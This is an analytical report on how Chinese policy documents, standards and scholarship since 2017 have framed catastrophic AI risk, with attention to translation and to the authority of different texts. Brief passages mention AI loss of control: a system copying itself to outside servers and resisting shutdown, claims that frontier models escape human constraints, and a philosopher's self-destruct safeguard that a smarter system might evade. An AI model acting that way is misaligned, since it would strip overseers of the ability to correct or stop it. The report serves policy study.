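# How Chinese scholarship and policy documents have framed catastrophic AI risk since 2017

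## What counts as catastrophic AI risk in Chinese texts, and whose views do the texts express?

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for developing artificial intelligence. Since then Chinese leaders, regulators, standards bodies and academics have written a great deal about AI's dangers, mostly about online information, privacy, fairness and social stability. A smaller but growing part of this writing concerns catastrophic (or extreme) risk, meaning the possibility that AI causes mass death, irreversible loss of human control or harm of similar scale. "Existential" risk is narrower and refers to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. "Loss of control" translates *shikong* (失控), which in its strong sense means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chinese authors also use *shikong* for much smaller failures, so its meaning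 depends on context.

### Four kinds of concern

Content security means controlling politically sensitive, illegal or socially harmful information that AI systems produce or spread. A 2022 regulation on "deep synthesis", the official name for AI-generated or AI-altered text, sound and images, requires such material to "adhere to the correct political direction". The translation is from *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), a study by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, of the country's first binding AI rules.

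Ethical concerns centre on the treatment of individuals, above all privacy and bias. Regulators' April 2023 draft rules on generative AI, for example, barred systems from discriminating by race or sex. Social harms affect a whole population, as when people lose jobs or become dependent on a product. A 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms protects workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm and forbids companies to design for addiction. Worry about employment has since grown sharply. Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of displacement has spread from ordinary people to the policy community and, as far as outsiders can tell, to senior officials, who are now also concerned about the public's anxiety.

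Extreme risks include the misuse of AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They also include loss of control in the strong sense, such as a system that copies itself to outside servers and resists every attempt to shut it down.

Chinese authors rarely keep these concerns apart. One example is *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published in November 2026 under the byline Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). A single paragraph covers deepfakes and algorithmic bias, then AI-automated attacks on water and power systems, then autonomous weapons. The author warns only at the end that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations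 and threaten human survival. Anyone counting Chinese texts about extreme risk has to decide whether to include a text that mixes it with other concerns in this way.

Ethics rules are also hard to classify. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes trial measures that require outside experts to review certain high-risk projects. These include systems that can mobilise public opinion and systems that make highly autonomous decisions. Reviewing highly autonomous systems could be an early form of oversight against loss of control, or an ordinary ethical precaution about automated decisions.

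### One word for safety and security

Qing Yuan's paragraph puts everything from faked recordings of politicians to human extinction under a single heading, *anquan* risks. *Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a translator into English has to choose between them.

Translating *anquan* as "safety" rather than "security" can change the claim. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, adopted a long reform programme with one clause on *rengong zhineng anquan*, "AI *anquan*". In the official English text of the CCP Central Committee's *Resolution on Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024), the Party promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". For the same clause, Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third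 Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) has "AI security supervision system". The official wording will probably make readers think of dangerous machines, while Bloomberg's may make them think of hackers, spies or censors.

The clause's context narrows its possible meanings. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, observed that it falls under public security governance, after disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, while generative AI content comes up in another part of the resolution. He concluded that the leadership meant large-scale threats to the public rather than content. The inference is sound but leaves much open. The drafters put AI *anquan* in the same sentence as cybersecurity, which would also fit a worry about networks. The Party's own commentary also differed in emphasis. An official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms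 of international relations, while an op-ed in the *People's Daily* called for work on the controllability of large general-purpose models.

In other texts, *anquan* appears to refer to political and social concerns rather than catastrophic risk. Companies that register an algorithm with the government must complete an *anquan* self-assessment. Sheehan says these assessments were meant to stop politically sensitive content and infringements of citizens' economic and social rights. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites a set of official standards from March 2025 as evidence that Chinese regulators and people in freer societies disagree about what makes a system safe. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. When Xi Jinping called in 2018 for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable, Sheehan thinks the context suggested national control over the technology and had little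 to do with whether a machine obeys its operators.

### The ladder of texts

The authority of a Chinese text depends on who issued it. The table runs from most to least authoritative.

| Type of text | Who writes it | Force | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decisions, leaders' speeches | Central Committee, Politburo, Xi Jinping | Binds Party members; sets priorities for all ministries | The top leadership accepts the wording, often without having settled the details |
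| Laws and regulations | The National People's Congress passes laws; the State Council and ministries issue regulations | Legally binding, with penalties | What officials are prepared to enforce |
| Ministry guidance, ethical norms | Ministries and their expert committees | Often soft law: it guides conduct without legal penalties | What one part of the government wants |
| Standards and frameworks | Technical committees of officials, companies and academics | Mostly voluntary, though regulators may use them to judge compliance | How specialists break a risk into parts, and which rules may follow |
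| Think-tank reports | Institutes attached to ministries or universities | None | Which ideas circulate close to officials |
| Journal articles | Academics | None | The range of publishable argument |
| Scientists' remarks | Individuals | None | The speaker's own view, within what is safe to voice |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of the internet and AI, wrote most of the early binding rules. The CAC exists to control online content, and China Media Project places it directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department. In his 2023 study, Sheehan describes the CAC as a hub that brings topics to the Central Committee and drafts rules once the Committee approves. It often borrows experts from other ministries' think tanks, then collects co-signatures to secure cooperation. Nine bodies signed its 2021 guidance on algorithms. TC260, the national technical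 committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the CAC's guidance and published three AI Safety Governance Frameworks between 2024 and 2026.

The Ministry of Science and Technology had a large part in the 2017 plan, and its expert committee produced principles in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021. It did not sign the regulations on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology signed both. The latter also supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that tests models and writes about them. In December 2024 the same ministry set up its own AI standards committee, with a working group on *anquan*. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, writes fewer AI rules, but Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter on Chinese policy, that its minister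 addressed the subject in 2025. A security minister's remarks are good evidence of what the intelligence service is watching, but much weaker evidence of what the CAC will regulate.

These bodies compete with each other. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025), a Dutch research institute, calls Chinese AI policymaking "highly contested" despite the central government's influence. So a 2021 norm from the science ministry's committee is poor evidence of the CAC's views at the time, and the views in any one body's texts usually can't be attributed to China as a whole.

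Some publications, such as *Qiushi*, fit no single rung. *Qiushi* is a Party organ, but a signed essay there is not a Party decision. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post that collected reactions to Qing Yuan's essay, reports that Sheehan considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest yet in an outlet this authoritative. The post adds that others may take the essay for the journal's own view. Both readings can be right. Publication in *Qiushi* shows that the idea of existential risk from AI has become respectable at a high level, but it does not commit any ministry to anything.

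State media also reprint the views of outsiders. *Superintelligence development* (*China Daily*, 2026) is an interview in which Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues for putting safety first in the pursuit of superintelligence. The interviewer was a *People's Daily* commentator, but the editors added a note that the views may not be those of *China Daily*. The interview therefore belongs among the least authoritative texts, even though a state newspaper published it.

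Counting each repetition of official language as a new expression of concern also overstates how many people have thought about AI risk independently. In April 2025 a Politburo statement called for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response systems for AI. After a speech by Xi in July 2026, the state news agency Xinhua's commentary *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) ("Let AI keep improving the wellbeing of humanity") gave almost the same list. The commentary also set out the four points of Xi's speech, including one on risk awareness and control, and Qing Yuan repeated all four in November. The repetition does show that the formula is now standard.

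### How scholars' ideas reach policy

Sheehan models the process as a "policy funnel" with four layers: events in the world, the ideology of Xi and the Party, a "world of ideas" in which experts and others argue, and finally the bureaucracy. Proposals move back and forth between the layers. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms are an example. In 2017 the Party turned against ByteDance, whose apps used algorithms to choose each reader's news, because officials thought this weakened their control over public discussion. While the CAC and others worked on a response, academics and journalists documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food delivery workers, and public anger followed. The final regulation focused on content controls but also included worker protections. Scholars had therefore influenced the content of the regulation, although they had not set its agenda.

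Views on extreme risks have reached the government mainly through advisory committees. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that Chinese technology executives have less appetite and less room for public policy debate than their American counterparts, and academics fill most of the government's advisory bodies. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the science ministry's expert committee and is also an outside adviser to the State Council. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts him among the "policy entrepreneurs" behind CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, along with Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award.

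The 2021 norms from Xue's committee included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In October 2023 Xi put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative with nearly the same words. This sequence suggests that the committee was the source of the wording but doesn't prove it, since human control was by then a common idea in AI ethics around the world.

A phrase gains authority once it enters a Party decision. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* notes that the Third Plenum resolution contains some 300 reform measures with a 2029 deadline. AI *anquan* takes up only half a sentence, but in the closing articles the Central Committee orders Party committees at every level to carry out its decisions, tells departments to set tasks and timelines, and promises inspections. Officials who want money or staff for AI oversight can now cite the clause, and ignoring it is risky.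 Party publishing houses then explain the resolution to members. One of their study guides, *党的二十届三中全会《决定》学习辅导百问*, goes through it in questions and answers, and the Washington think tank CSIS has translated part of the guide.

More detail came later, from lower-level bodies. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), like other commentary, criticized the resolution for having few specifics, and looked to TC260's first framework, released that September, for more clarity on AI.

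A long think-tank report is detailed but not binding. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, compares a CAICT white paper on AI-generated content with a vice minister's remarks, a cabinet meeting summary and a journal article. Creemers, who teaches modern Chinese studies at Leiden, found that all four describe the technology, list its gains and risks, and recommend policy to suit goals the leadership has already set. Threats to the regime, including undesirable content, come first among the risks. Readers can use think-tank reports to see which arguments officials have at hand, but can infer little about official priorities from the reports' length.

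### Limits of the evidence

Most foreign analysis depends on translation. Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025), in *China x AI Reference list*, an annotated guide to the field, warn that machine translation misses the ideological weight of particular words and that official English versions sometimes differ meaningfully from the Chinese. The plenum clause is a mild example, where Sheehan's more literal "supervision and regulation" sounds much firmer than the official "oversight". In *Qiushi* the disputed term is *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), which can mean the "intelligence explosion" of AI theory, in which AI systems improve AI systems ever faster, but which some Chinese readers take as a looser "burst" of intelligence. Translations also arrive late. *Translation Snapshot*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes guidelines on AI standards that were published in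 Chinese in July 2024 and in CSET's English translation in October 2025.

Censorship affects what the texts can reveal. Sheehan judged in 2023 that debate on AI regulation had been unusually open by Chinese standards, partly because the questions are technical and no ministry had decades of interests to defend. Still, few participants will argue against the Party's ideology, and a proposal that contradicts Xi's stated wishes will not advance. Published authors may therefore agree less than they appear to, and silence on a topic is weak evidence that nobody worries about it. Some also suspect that talk of extreme risk is meant for foreigners. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* provides some evidence against this for scientists, since most of the remarks it collects were speeches and posts in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and were not promoted abroad. It is harder to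 judge whether official statements are sincere, and their wording alone is not enough to tell.

Private views can differ from the public record. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier models and tighter chip export controls against China. China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". Yet *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2026) reports that scepticism was more common than rejection among Chinese technologists and policy experts. In conversation, some influential figures expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing down. Outsiders cannot check such conversations, and people willing to have them with American researchers are unlikely to be typical.

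Finally, much of the drafting happens in private. Regulators often publish a draft for comment, but only after ministries have bargained over it, and some drafts are never published. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a national AI law, and Sheehan thought a draft might come out that year or the next. Two years later the legislature's annual plan listed no such bill. Foreign readers instead have scholars' proposals, such as the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences model law in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023). It is an "expert suggestion draft", according to its title page, and no government body has adopted it.

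## How did policy documents from 2017 to 2021 treat AI risk?

From 2017 to 2021, Chinese policymakers treated AI mainly as an industry to build, and its risks mainly as problems of employment, privacy, fairness and legal responsibility. The clearest examples are the State Council's national plan of July 2017; the Beijing AI Principles, which a Beijing research institute released in May 2019; and the Governance Principles of June 2019 and Ethical Norms of September 2021, both from the science ministry's expert committee. None of the four describes a catastrophe caused by AI, and the word *shikong* ("loss of control") does not appear in the Chinese text of the plan or of the committee's two documents. All four contain wording that comes close to the subject, but that wording often meant something quite different at the time.

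### The 2017 plan

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan called for China to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Its targets for regulation were vaguer: ethical norms and rules in some fields by 2020, a first system of laws and "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025, and a fuller system by 2030. The Ministry of Science and Technology took charge of carrying out the plan.

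DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) says near the beginning that AI may change the structure of employment, violate privacy, challenge international norms and have an "impact on legal and social theories". (The Chinese original has "social ethics", not "social theories".) The drafters expected these problems to affect government, economic security, social stability and global governance.

Most of the detail comes much later, in two of the plan's six "guarantee measures". The first covers law and ethics, including civil and criminal liability, privacy and codes of conduct for developers. Self-driving cars and service robots were to get safety rules first, because they were closest to wide use. The second measure would create a system for supervising and evaluating AI *anquan*. It covers AI's effects on national security and state secrets, the oversight of algorithms from design to use, and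 penalties for companies that abuse data. The two measures and the opening paragraph make up about a twentieth of the plan, by a rough character count.

*Anquan* also appears elsewhere, often as something the drafters wanted AI to provide. They called for AI in policing, counter-terrorism, food inspection and disaster warning. They also thought its ability to detect shifts in public psychology early was irreplaceable for keeping society stable.

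Most of the plan's long-term research is on AI capabilities. One goal is "hybrid" intelligence, combining people and machines, whose learning and thinking would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". A list of research topics includes *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which DigiChina translated as "common AI". It is now the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The drafters attached no warning to either, but they did ask for continuing forecasts of AI's development and studies of its social and economic effects. They listed employment as the near-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one. If they had been seriously worried about superhuman machines, they would probably have included them as a long-term concern.

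The plan comes closest to discussing extreme risk when it mentions "robot alienation" (机器人异化). It lists this, alongside safety supervision, as a major problem that countries share and should study together, but does not define it. *Yihua* is the standard Chinese translation of Marx's "alienation", in which people's own products come to dominate them, and it can also mean turning into something foreign or hostile. The phrase could therefore refer to robots that turn on their makers, or to people estranged from their work and each other. It is too brief to show that the State Council feared runaway AI, but it does show that the drafters had encountered some such idea.

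Searching the plan's English translation for modern safety terms can mislead. For example, AI safety researchers now regard "self-preservation" as a warning sign in a model's behaviour, but the translation uses it for a design goal of "swarm intelligence", systems that pool the contributions of many people online. The original Chinese term (自我维持) is closer to "self-sustaining".

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, offer a likely explanation for the plan's priorities. Chinese leaders at the time understood AI through particular applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation, and believed that China had to catch up. Investors were also keen, and Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. Singer and Sheehan call 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era", a time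 of heavy investment and minimal regulation.

### "Safe/secure, reliable and controllable"

The plan's paragraph on dangers ends with a promise to ensure that AI development is *anquan* (safe or secure), *kekao* (reliable) and *kekong* (controllable). This became the leadership's standard formula for AI risk. Xi used it at a Politburo study session in October 2018. DigiChina notes that the Peking University computer scientist Gao Wen gave the presentation at that session. According to an English-language report of the session, Xi called for better risk analysis and stronger precautions to protect the people's interests and national security, and then for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable.

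"Controllable" may mean that the nation controls the technology, though an English reader may take it to mean that a machine obeys its operators. The evidence for the national reading comes largely from an older phrase, *anquan kekong* (安全可控), "secure and controllable". The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) traces its history. Chinese officials had used the phrase for at least five years by 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance intensified worries about networks built on American equipment. Commentators had already nicknamed eight companies, including Cisco, Microsoft and Apple, the "Eight Guardian Warriors", and compared them to the foreign armies that had invaded Beijing.

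In September 2014, rules for banks gave the phrase "secure and controllable" a concrete meaning. Certain software and hardware had to be based on Chinese intellectual property, with a "controllable" supply chain and government-certified encryption, and suppliers had to deposit their source code with the banking regulator. The government suspended the rules in 2015 after American objections, but the CAC returned to the idea in February 2017, five months before the AI plan, in draft rules for reviewing IT products. Reviewers were to judge whether a product was secure and controllable, including the risk that someone might illegally control it, interfere with it or interrupt its operation.

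Other evidence also points to foreign dependence. According to Brookings' *China as a cyber great power*, Xi has argued for adopting foreign technology only where it is "controllable". Graham Webster, one of the 2017 plan's translators, told a US congressional commission that Chinese analysts and officials had contrasted "secure and controllable" systems with the products of the eight American firms.

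The national-control reading is plausible given this history, but it fits some passages of the AI plan badly. The slogan follows a list of problems, such as lost jobs and invaded privacy, that a Chinese supplier could cause as easily as a foreign one. The plan later promises to keep AI's development within a "secure and controllable" range, just after mentioning employment and social ethics. Where it calls for home-grown technology, such as a platform for self-driving cars, it uses another word, *zizhu* (自主, "autonomous" or "indigenous"). So "controllable" in the plan probably meant that the Chinese state could manage AI and its effects on society, with independence from foreign suppliers as one part of this.

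The phrase "secure/safe and controllable" also acquired a technical meaning early on. It is the fifth of the expert committee's 2019 principles, under which AI systems should be transparent, explainable, robust and resistant to tampering. This meaning is much closer to engineering than to trade policy. Both meanings have remained in use, so the sense of "controllable" depends on the passage. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal published a series on strategy whose title paired AI *anquan* with *zizhu kekong*, "autonomous and controllable" development. At a Politburo session in April 2025, Xi called for an "autonomously controllable" AI system, in CSET's translation, while discussing chips and basic software. According to Beijing Review, he used the old slogan at the same session when discussing risk warning and emergency response.

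### Two sets of principles in 2019

The first of the four texts to connect AGI with risk was the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, released on 25 May 2019 by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting. According to Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles*, the document was endorsed by Peking University, Tsinghua University, several national institutes, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Zhu's *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2022) counts it among three "government-backed" documents on AI ethics from this period. The principles had no legal force, and the endorsements are better evidence of what scientists and companies considered respectable than of official policy.

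Seven of the fifteen principles concern research and development, three concern use and five concern governance. Most address common concerns such as bias, privacy, informed consent, monopolies and employment. Under one, "Control Risks", developers should keep improving the robustness and controllability of their systems. *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and the English version of this principle uses "security" for data, "safety and security" for the AI system and "safety" for its surroundings.

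The fifteenth principle, "Long-term Planning", encourages scientists to keep studying the "potential risks" of AGI, superintelligence and "Augmented Intelligence". It also recommends "strategic designs" to ensure that AI always benefits society and nature. No other passage in the four texts refers so directly to the technology behind later fears of extreme risk. But Zeng and his colleagues did not explain what the risks might be, how serious they were or who should pay for the research.

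Another principle calls for global cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race" and to cope with AI's impact in the spirit of "Optimizing Symbiosis" (优化共生). It does not specify the parties to this symbiosis. When Zeng presented the principles, Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) quoted him as hoping that cooperation between organisations, institutions and countries would bring "harmony and optimal symbiosis". Zhu interprets the phrase as symbiosis between humans and AI and traces it to the traditional Chinese philosophy of harmony.

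An interview that Zhu quotes supports this interpretation. Zeng called human-centred principles "somewhat short-sighted", partly because they neglect nature and partly because future AI might become conscious or a moral agent. He argued that people would also have to change if they shared a society with such systems. He was clearly concerned about advanced AI, but he was not simply asking for tighter human control. Keeping an AI system permanently under human command might be wrong if the system were a moral agent.

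Zeng later proposed harmonious symbiosis as a core value for UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Several Asian and African experts and government representatives supported him, but others objected to the word "harmony" and to "a community with a shared future for mankind", a phrase Chinese diplomats often use. The final text, which all 193 member states adopted, refers instead to "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". It still requires that AI not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment.

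On 17 June 2019, three weeks after the Beijing document, the science ministry's expert committee published its Governance Principles. The ministry had set up the committee that March, under Xue Lan. DigiChina lists seven members, including Zeng, the Peking University computer scientist Huang Tiejun, and representatives of the retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition company Megvii. Drafting the principles was the committee's main task for the year, and it collected suggestions online before finalizing the text.

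The eight principles deal mainly with fairness, privacy, shared benefits, responsibility and cooperation. The committee addresses advanced AI only in the last sentence of the last principle, on "agile governance". DigiChina translates the relevant clause as "research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". The Chinese is somewhat stronger because "future" describes the AI rather than the risks, as in "future, more advanced AI" (未来更高级人工智能). The committee ends the sentence by asking that AI always develop in a direction beneficial to "humanity" (人类), according to a Chinese copy held by Sun Yat-sen University. DigiChina's translation has "society" instead.

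This closely resembles the Beijing document's fifteenth principle, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because Zeng was involved in both documents. The ministry's committee left out the terms AGI and superintelligence, which the research institute had used. Perhaps some members thought the terms too speculative for an official text, or wanted wording that would not become dated. By mid-2019, a body attached to the central government had asked for research on the risks of AI more advanced than any that existed then.

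### Human control in the 2021 Ethical Norms

On 25 September 2021, the committee published its Ethical Norms, 25 articles for everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), notes in its introduction that the document has no penalties or method of enforcement. The committee said it had taken account of public concern about "privacy, bias, discrimination, fairness, and so on".

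Article 3 contains the instruction to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan calls this the first hint that specific concerns about frontier AI safety were entering Chinese policy discussion, but stresses that the norms were soft law from one ministry. It is the clearest statement of the idea in the four texts. But the words just before it suggest a more ordinary meaning. They give people the right to accept or refuse AI services, and to withdraw from an interaction with AI or stop an AI system at any time.

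CSET's translation puts the instruction about human control in its own sentence. In the science ministry's Chinese text, it is the final clause of the sentence containing the three rights, so the rights to refuse, leave or stop naturally read as a means of keeping AI under human control. CSET also translates the right to "suspend" (中止) a system as a right to "terminate" it. The Chinese words for "suspend" and "terminate" sound identical, but the one in the norms suggests a pause.

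Later articles expand on the same consumer rights. Suppliers must give users a simple way to opt out of AI (Article 16), and everyone must respect people's right not to use an AI product (Article 19). Verdict, a business technology site, reported at the time that the norms focused on "enhancing user autonomy and protecting privacy".

Some of the wording does support a broader reading. Article 3 refers to *renlei* (人类), humankind, whereas Article 16 refers to *yonghu* (用户), users. Under Article 17, suppliers must monitor their systems, guard against systemic failures and be ready to help others intervene. Under Article 8, managers are to assess AI's potential risks, set up early warnings and practise "bottom-line thinking", a Party expression for preparing for the worst case. These precautions make sense for a dangerous system as well as a faulty one. But no article calls for developers to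 test whether a system might resist being stopped, or mentions a system with goals of its own.

The committee was most likely thinking of a person's right to switch off a product and a general principle that humans should remain in charge. That principle also covers runaway AI, which some members had surely thought about, given what Zeng had written two years earlier. The Governance Principles are a better candidate than Sheehan's choice for the first official text to touch on the dangers of advanced AI. They are vague about the danger but explicit that it would come from future systems.

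The ambiguity persisted after the norms were issued. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's security studies centre (CISS), found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a thing that no longer works according to rules or human wishes and one that humans can no longer direct and manage. The second meaning is much closer to catastrophe than the first, which would include a broken product.

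### Phrases that later texts took up

Outside these four texts, officials in 2021 were also working on matters other than catastrophic risk. The CAC was preparing its content-focused rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In January, TC260 issued a guide to the "ethical security risks" of AI, which include harm to individual rights, unfairness and blurred responsibility, according to a summary by SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards. Gao Wen co-wrote a paper that year on the catastrophic potential of AGI, but he also co-wrote an article on ethics supervision that covered machine rights, social trust, data security and legal liability. The article recommended widening regulation in stages as the technology advanced.

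Much of the later official language on extreme risk was already in use by 2021, including the demand for permanent human control that Xi repeated in 2023. In April 2025 the Politburo called for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. The State Council's 2017 plan had already asked for forecasts of AI's development, an early-warning mechanism and solutions for emergencies. But the plan was not describing machines that escape control. It proposed the early-warning mechanism in the same sentence as research on AI's implications for national security and the protection of state secrets.

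## What have Chinese philosophers, lawyers and social scientists worried about?

Chinese academics outside computer science have worried mostly about privacy, inequality and legal responsibility. A sizeable minority have also written about machines that might surpass people or escape their control, and have done so more openly than officials did in the policy documents of 2017 to 2021. These academics have asked what such machines would mean for human nature or the law more often than they have asked how to prevent a catastrophe.

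### A count of 262 articles

Zhu, a researcher at the University of Turku in Finland, counted how often Chinese academics raised each kind of concern. Zhu searched China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the database where Chinese scholars find most of their reading, for the single term 人工智能伦理 ("AI ethics"). The search covered 2011 to 2020 and was limited to journals in the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index, a list of influential titles. Zhu discarded 66 of the 328 results as irrelevant, read the other 262 articles line by line and coded each issue, example, proposal or guideline they mentioned. The issues alone received 745 codes. The shares and the last row below are calculated from Zhu's figures.

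| Issue | Count | Share of 745 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | 13.3% | Intrusive data collection, AI surveillance |
| Equality | 95 | 12.8% | Price discrimination, monopolies, unequal access to AI |
| Human agency | 88 | 11.8% | AI as a moral agent, AGI, the singularity |
| Responsibility | 58 | 7.8% | Whom to blame when a system does harm |
| Security | 50 | 6.7% | Malfunctions, arms races, deepfake propaganda |
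| Freedom | 49 | 6.6% | Filter bubbles, pressure towards uniformity |
| Autonomy | 42 | 5.6% | Excessive dependence on AI |
| Unemployment | 41 | 5.5% | Lost jobs |
| Legality | 39 | 5.2% | AI's place in criminal and intellectual property law |
| Transparency | 37 | 5.0% | Algorithms that nobody can explain |
| Remainder | 147 | 19.7% | Other issues, and articles that named none |

Zhu does not explicitly say whether these figures count articles or coded passages. They are probably passages, because Zhu gives the total for issues in codes and mentions "nearly half of the codes" under security. If so, human agency accounts for about one in eight of the issues raised. If the figures count articles, 88 of the 262 articles, or 34 percent, discussed it.

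Even the lower share overstates the attention to extreme risk. Zhu's examples of agency questions include whether a person can marry an AI and whether AGI should count as a moral agent, as well as what happens at the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human understanding. Zhu gives no separate figure for the singularity. Some fears of mass harm are counted under security instead, where nearly half the codes concern national security, including arms races and war.

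The authors' examples suggest that fiction and publicity influenced the debate. The most common case, with 28 mentions, was AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Authors used it to illustrate the threat to human agency. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics were mentioned 37 times, compared with 21 for the science ministry committee's Governance Principles. Authors mentioned Chinese companies much less often than foreign ones, and wrote little about their own government's use of facial recognition or social credit systems. Zhu wonders whether authors avoided domestic scandals or journals filtered them out. Either would make harms in China look rarer in the table, and futuristic dangers look more prominent.

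Zhu found a basic disagreement among scholars who discussed AGI or superintelligence, between those who insisted that humans must stay at the centre of ethics and those who thought Chinese tradition supported a different relationship with machines. Song Bing, for example, argued that Confucianism, Buddhism and Daoism all have moral roots that do not put humans at the centre, which makes Chinese people less fearful of AI as a moral agent. Zhu considers the question open because two studies of online opinion in China reached conflicting results.

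The scholars agreed more about remedies, which 166 of the articles proposed. Zhu's largest category, with 73 mentions, is "structural reform", which includes ethics committees, audits of algorithms, penalties and subsidies. New legislation had 69 mentions, ethical principles 52 and international cooperation only 23. Zhu concludes that Chinese scholars preferred binding law to weak principles that institutions write for themselves. Legislation's lead over ethical principles is modest, but the demand for penalties also supports this conclusion. China soon adopted binding rules on personal data and algorithms, although Zhu leaves open whether officials were responding to scholars or were increasing their control over technology companies anyway.

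Zhu's sample comes mostly from one year. Of the 328 articles, 289 dated from 2020 and only three from before 2019, and all were published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The sample may miss authors who wrote about AI "governance" instead of "ethics". The database also kept changing, and by January 2022 the same search returned many more articles. Only seven of the 262 had an author from the hard sciences, so the sample nearly excludes computer scientists, some of whom were giving stronger warnings.

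The statements collected in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) cannot be used to update these percentages, because Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, preferably by senior figures, and did not try to be systematic. For the years since ChatGPT, the evidence below comes from individual works, which show which arguments Chinese academics have published but not how common each one is.

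### Philosophers on machines that surpass people

Zhao Tingyang, a well-known philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, took superintelligence seriously early on. In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding compares him to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book on superintelligence made the subject famous. Zhao's near-term worries are a moral paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, AI weapons and people's alienation from one another. He regards superintelligence as a long-term existential risk and sets out conditions for surviving it.

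Two of the conditions are technical. Humanity would need practically unlimited energy, perhaps from very efficient solar power, so that people and machines had no reason to compete for it. Designers would also need to build into each AI system a kind of bomb that destroys it if it tries to modify its own programming. Zhao adds a political condition, a world order based on *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an ancient Chinese idea that he has developed into a theory of global politics. The proposals address real problems, but each seems incomplete. Abundant energy would remove only one source of conflict, and the bomb would fail if a system cleverer than its designers found a way around it.

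In 2022 Zhao published a short book on AI. Zhou's review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, begins by noting a vague belief that Chinese philosophy may struggle with the questions AI raises.

Other philosophers acknowledged the danger but remained optimistic. Han Shuifa of Peking University warns in the opening paragraph of *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of AI", 2019) that a superintelligence could dominate, enslave or even exterminate humanity. He thinks popular opinion is contradictory, because people deny that human nature must change but despair of keeping up with AI. He argues that people improve their own reason as they build better machines, and that from now on they will have to consciously take part in their own evolution. This addresses the fear of domination only if people can improve about as fast as their machines.

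Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, philosophers at Xiamen University, were also hopeful. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, written after the release of ChatGPT, they argued that the obstacles to more advanced AI could in principle be overcome and that machines might become conscious. They then used evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that humans and AI could live together in harmony, but this argument does not establish how likely harmony is.

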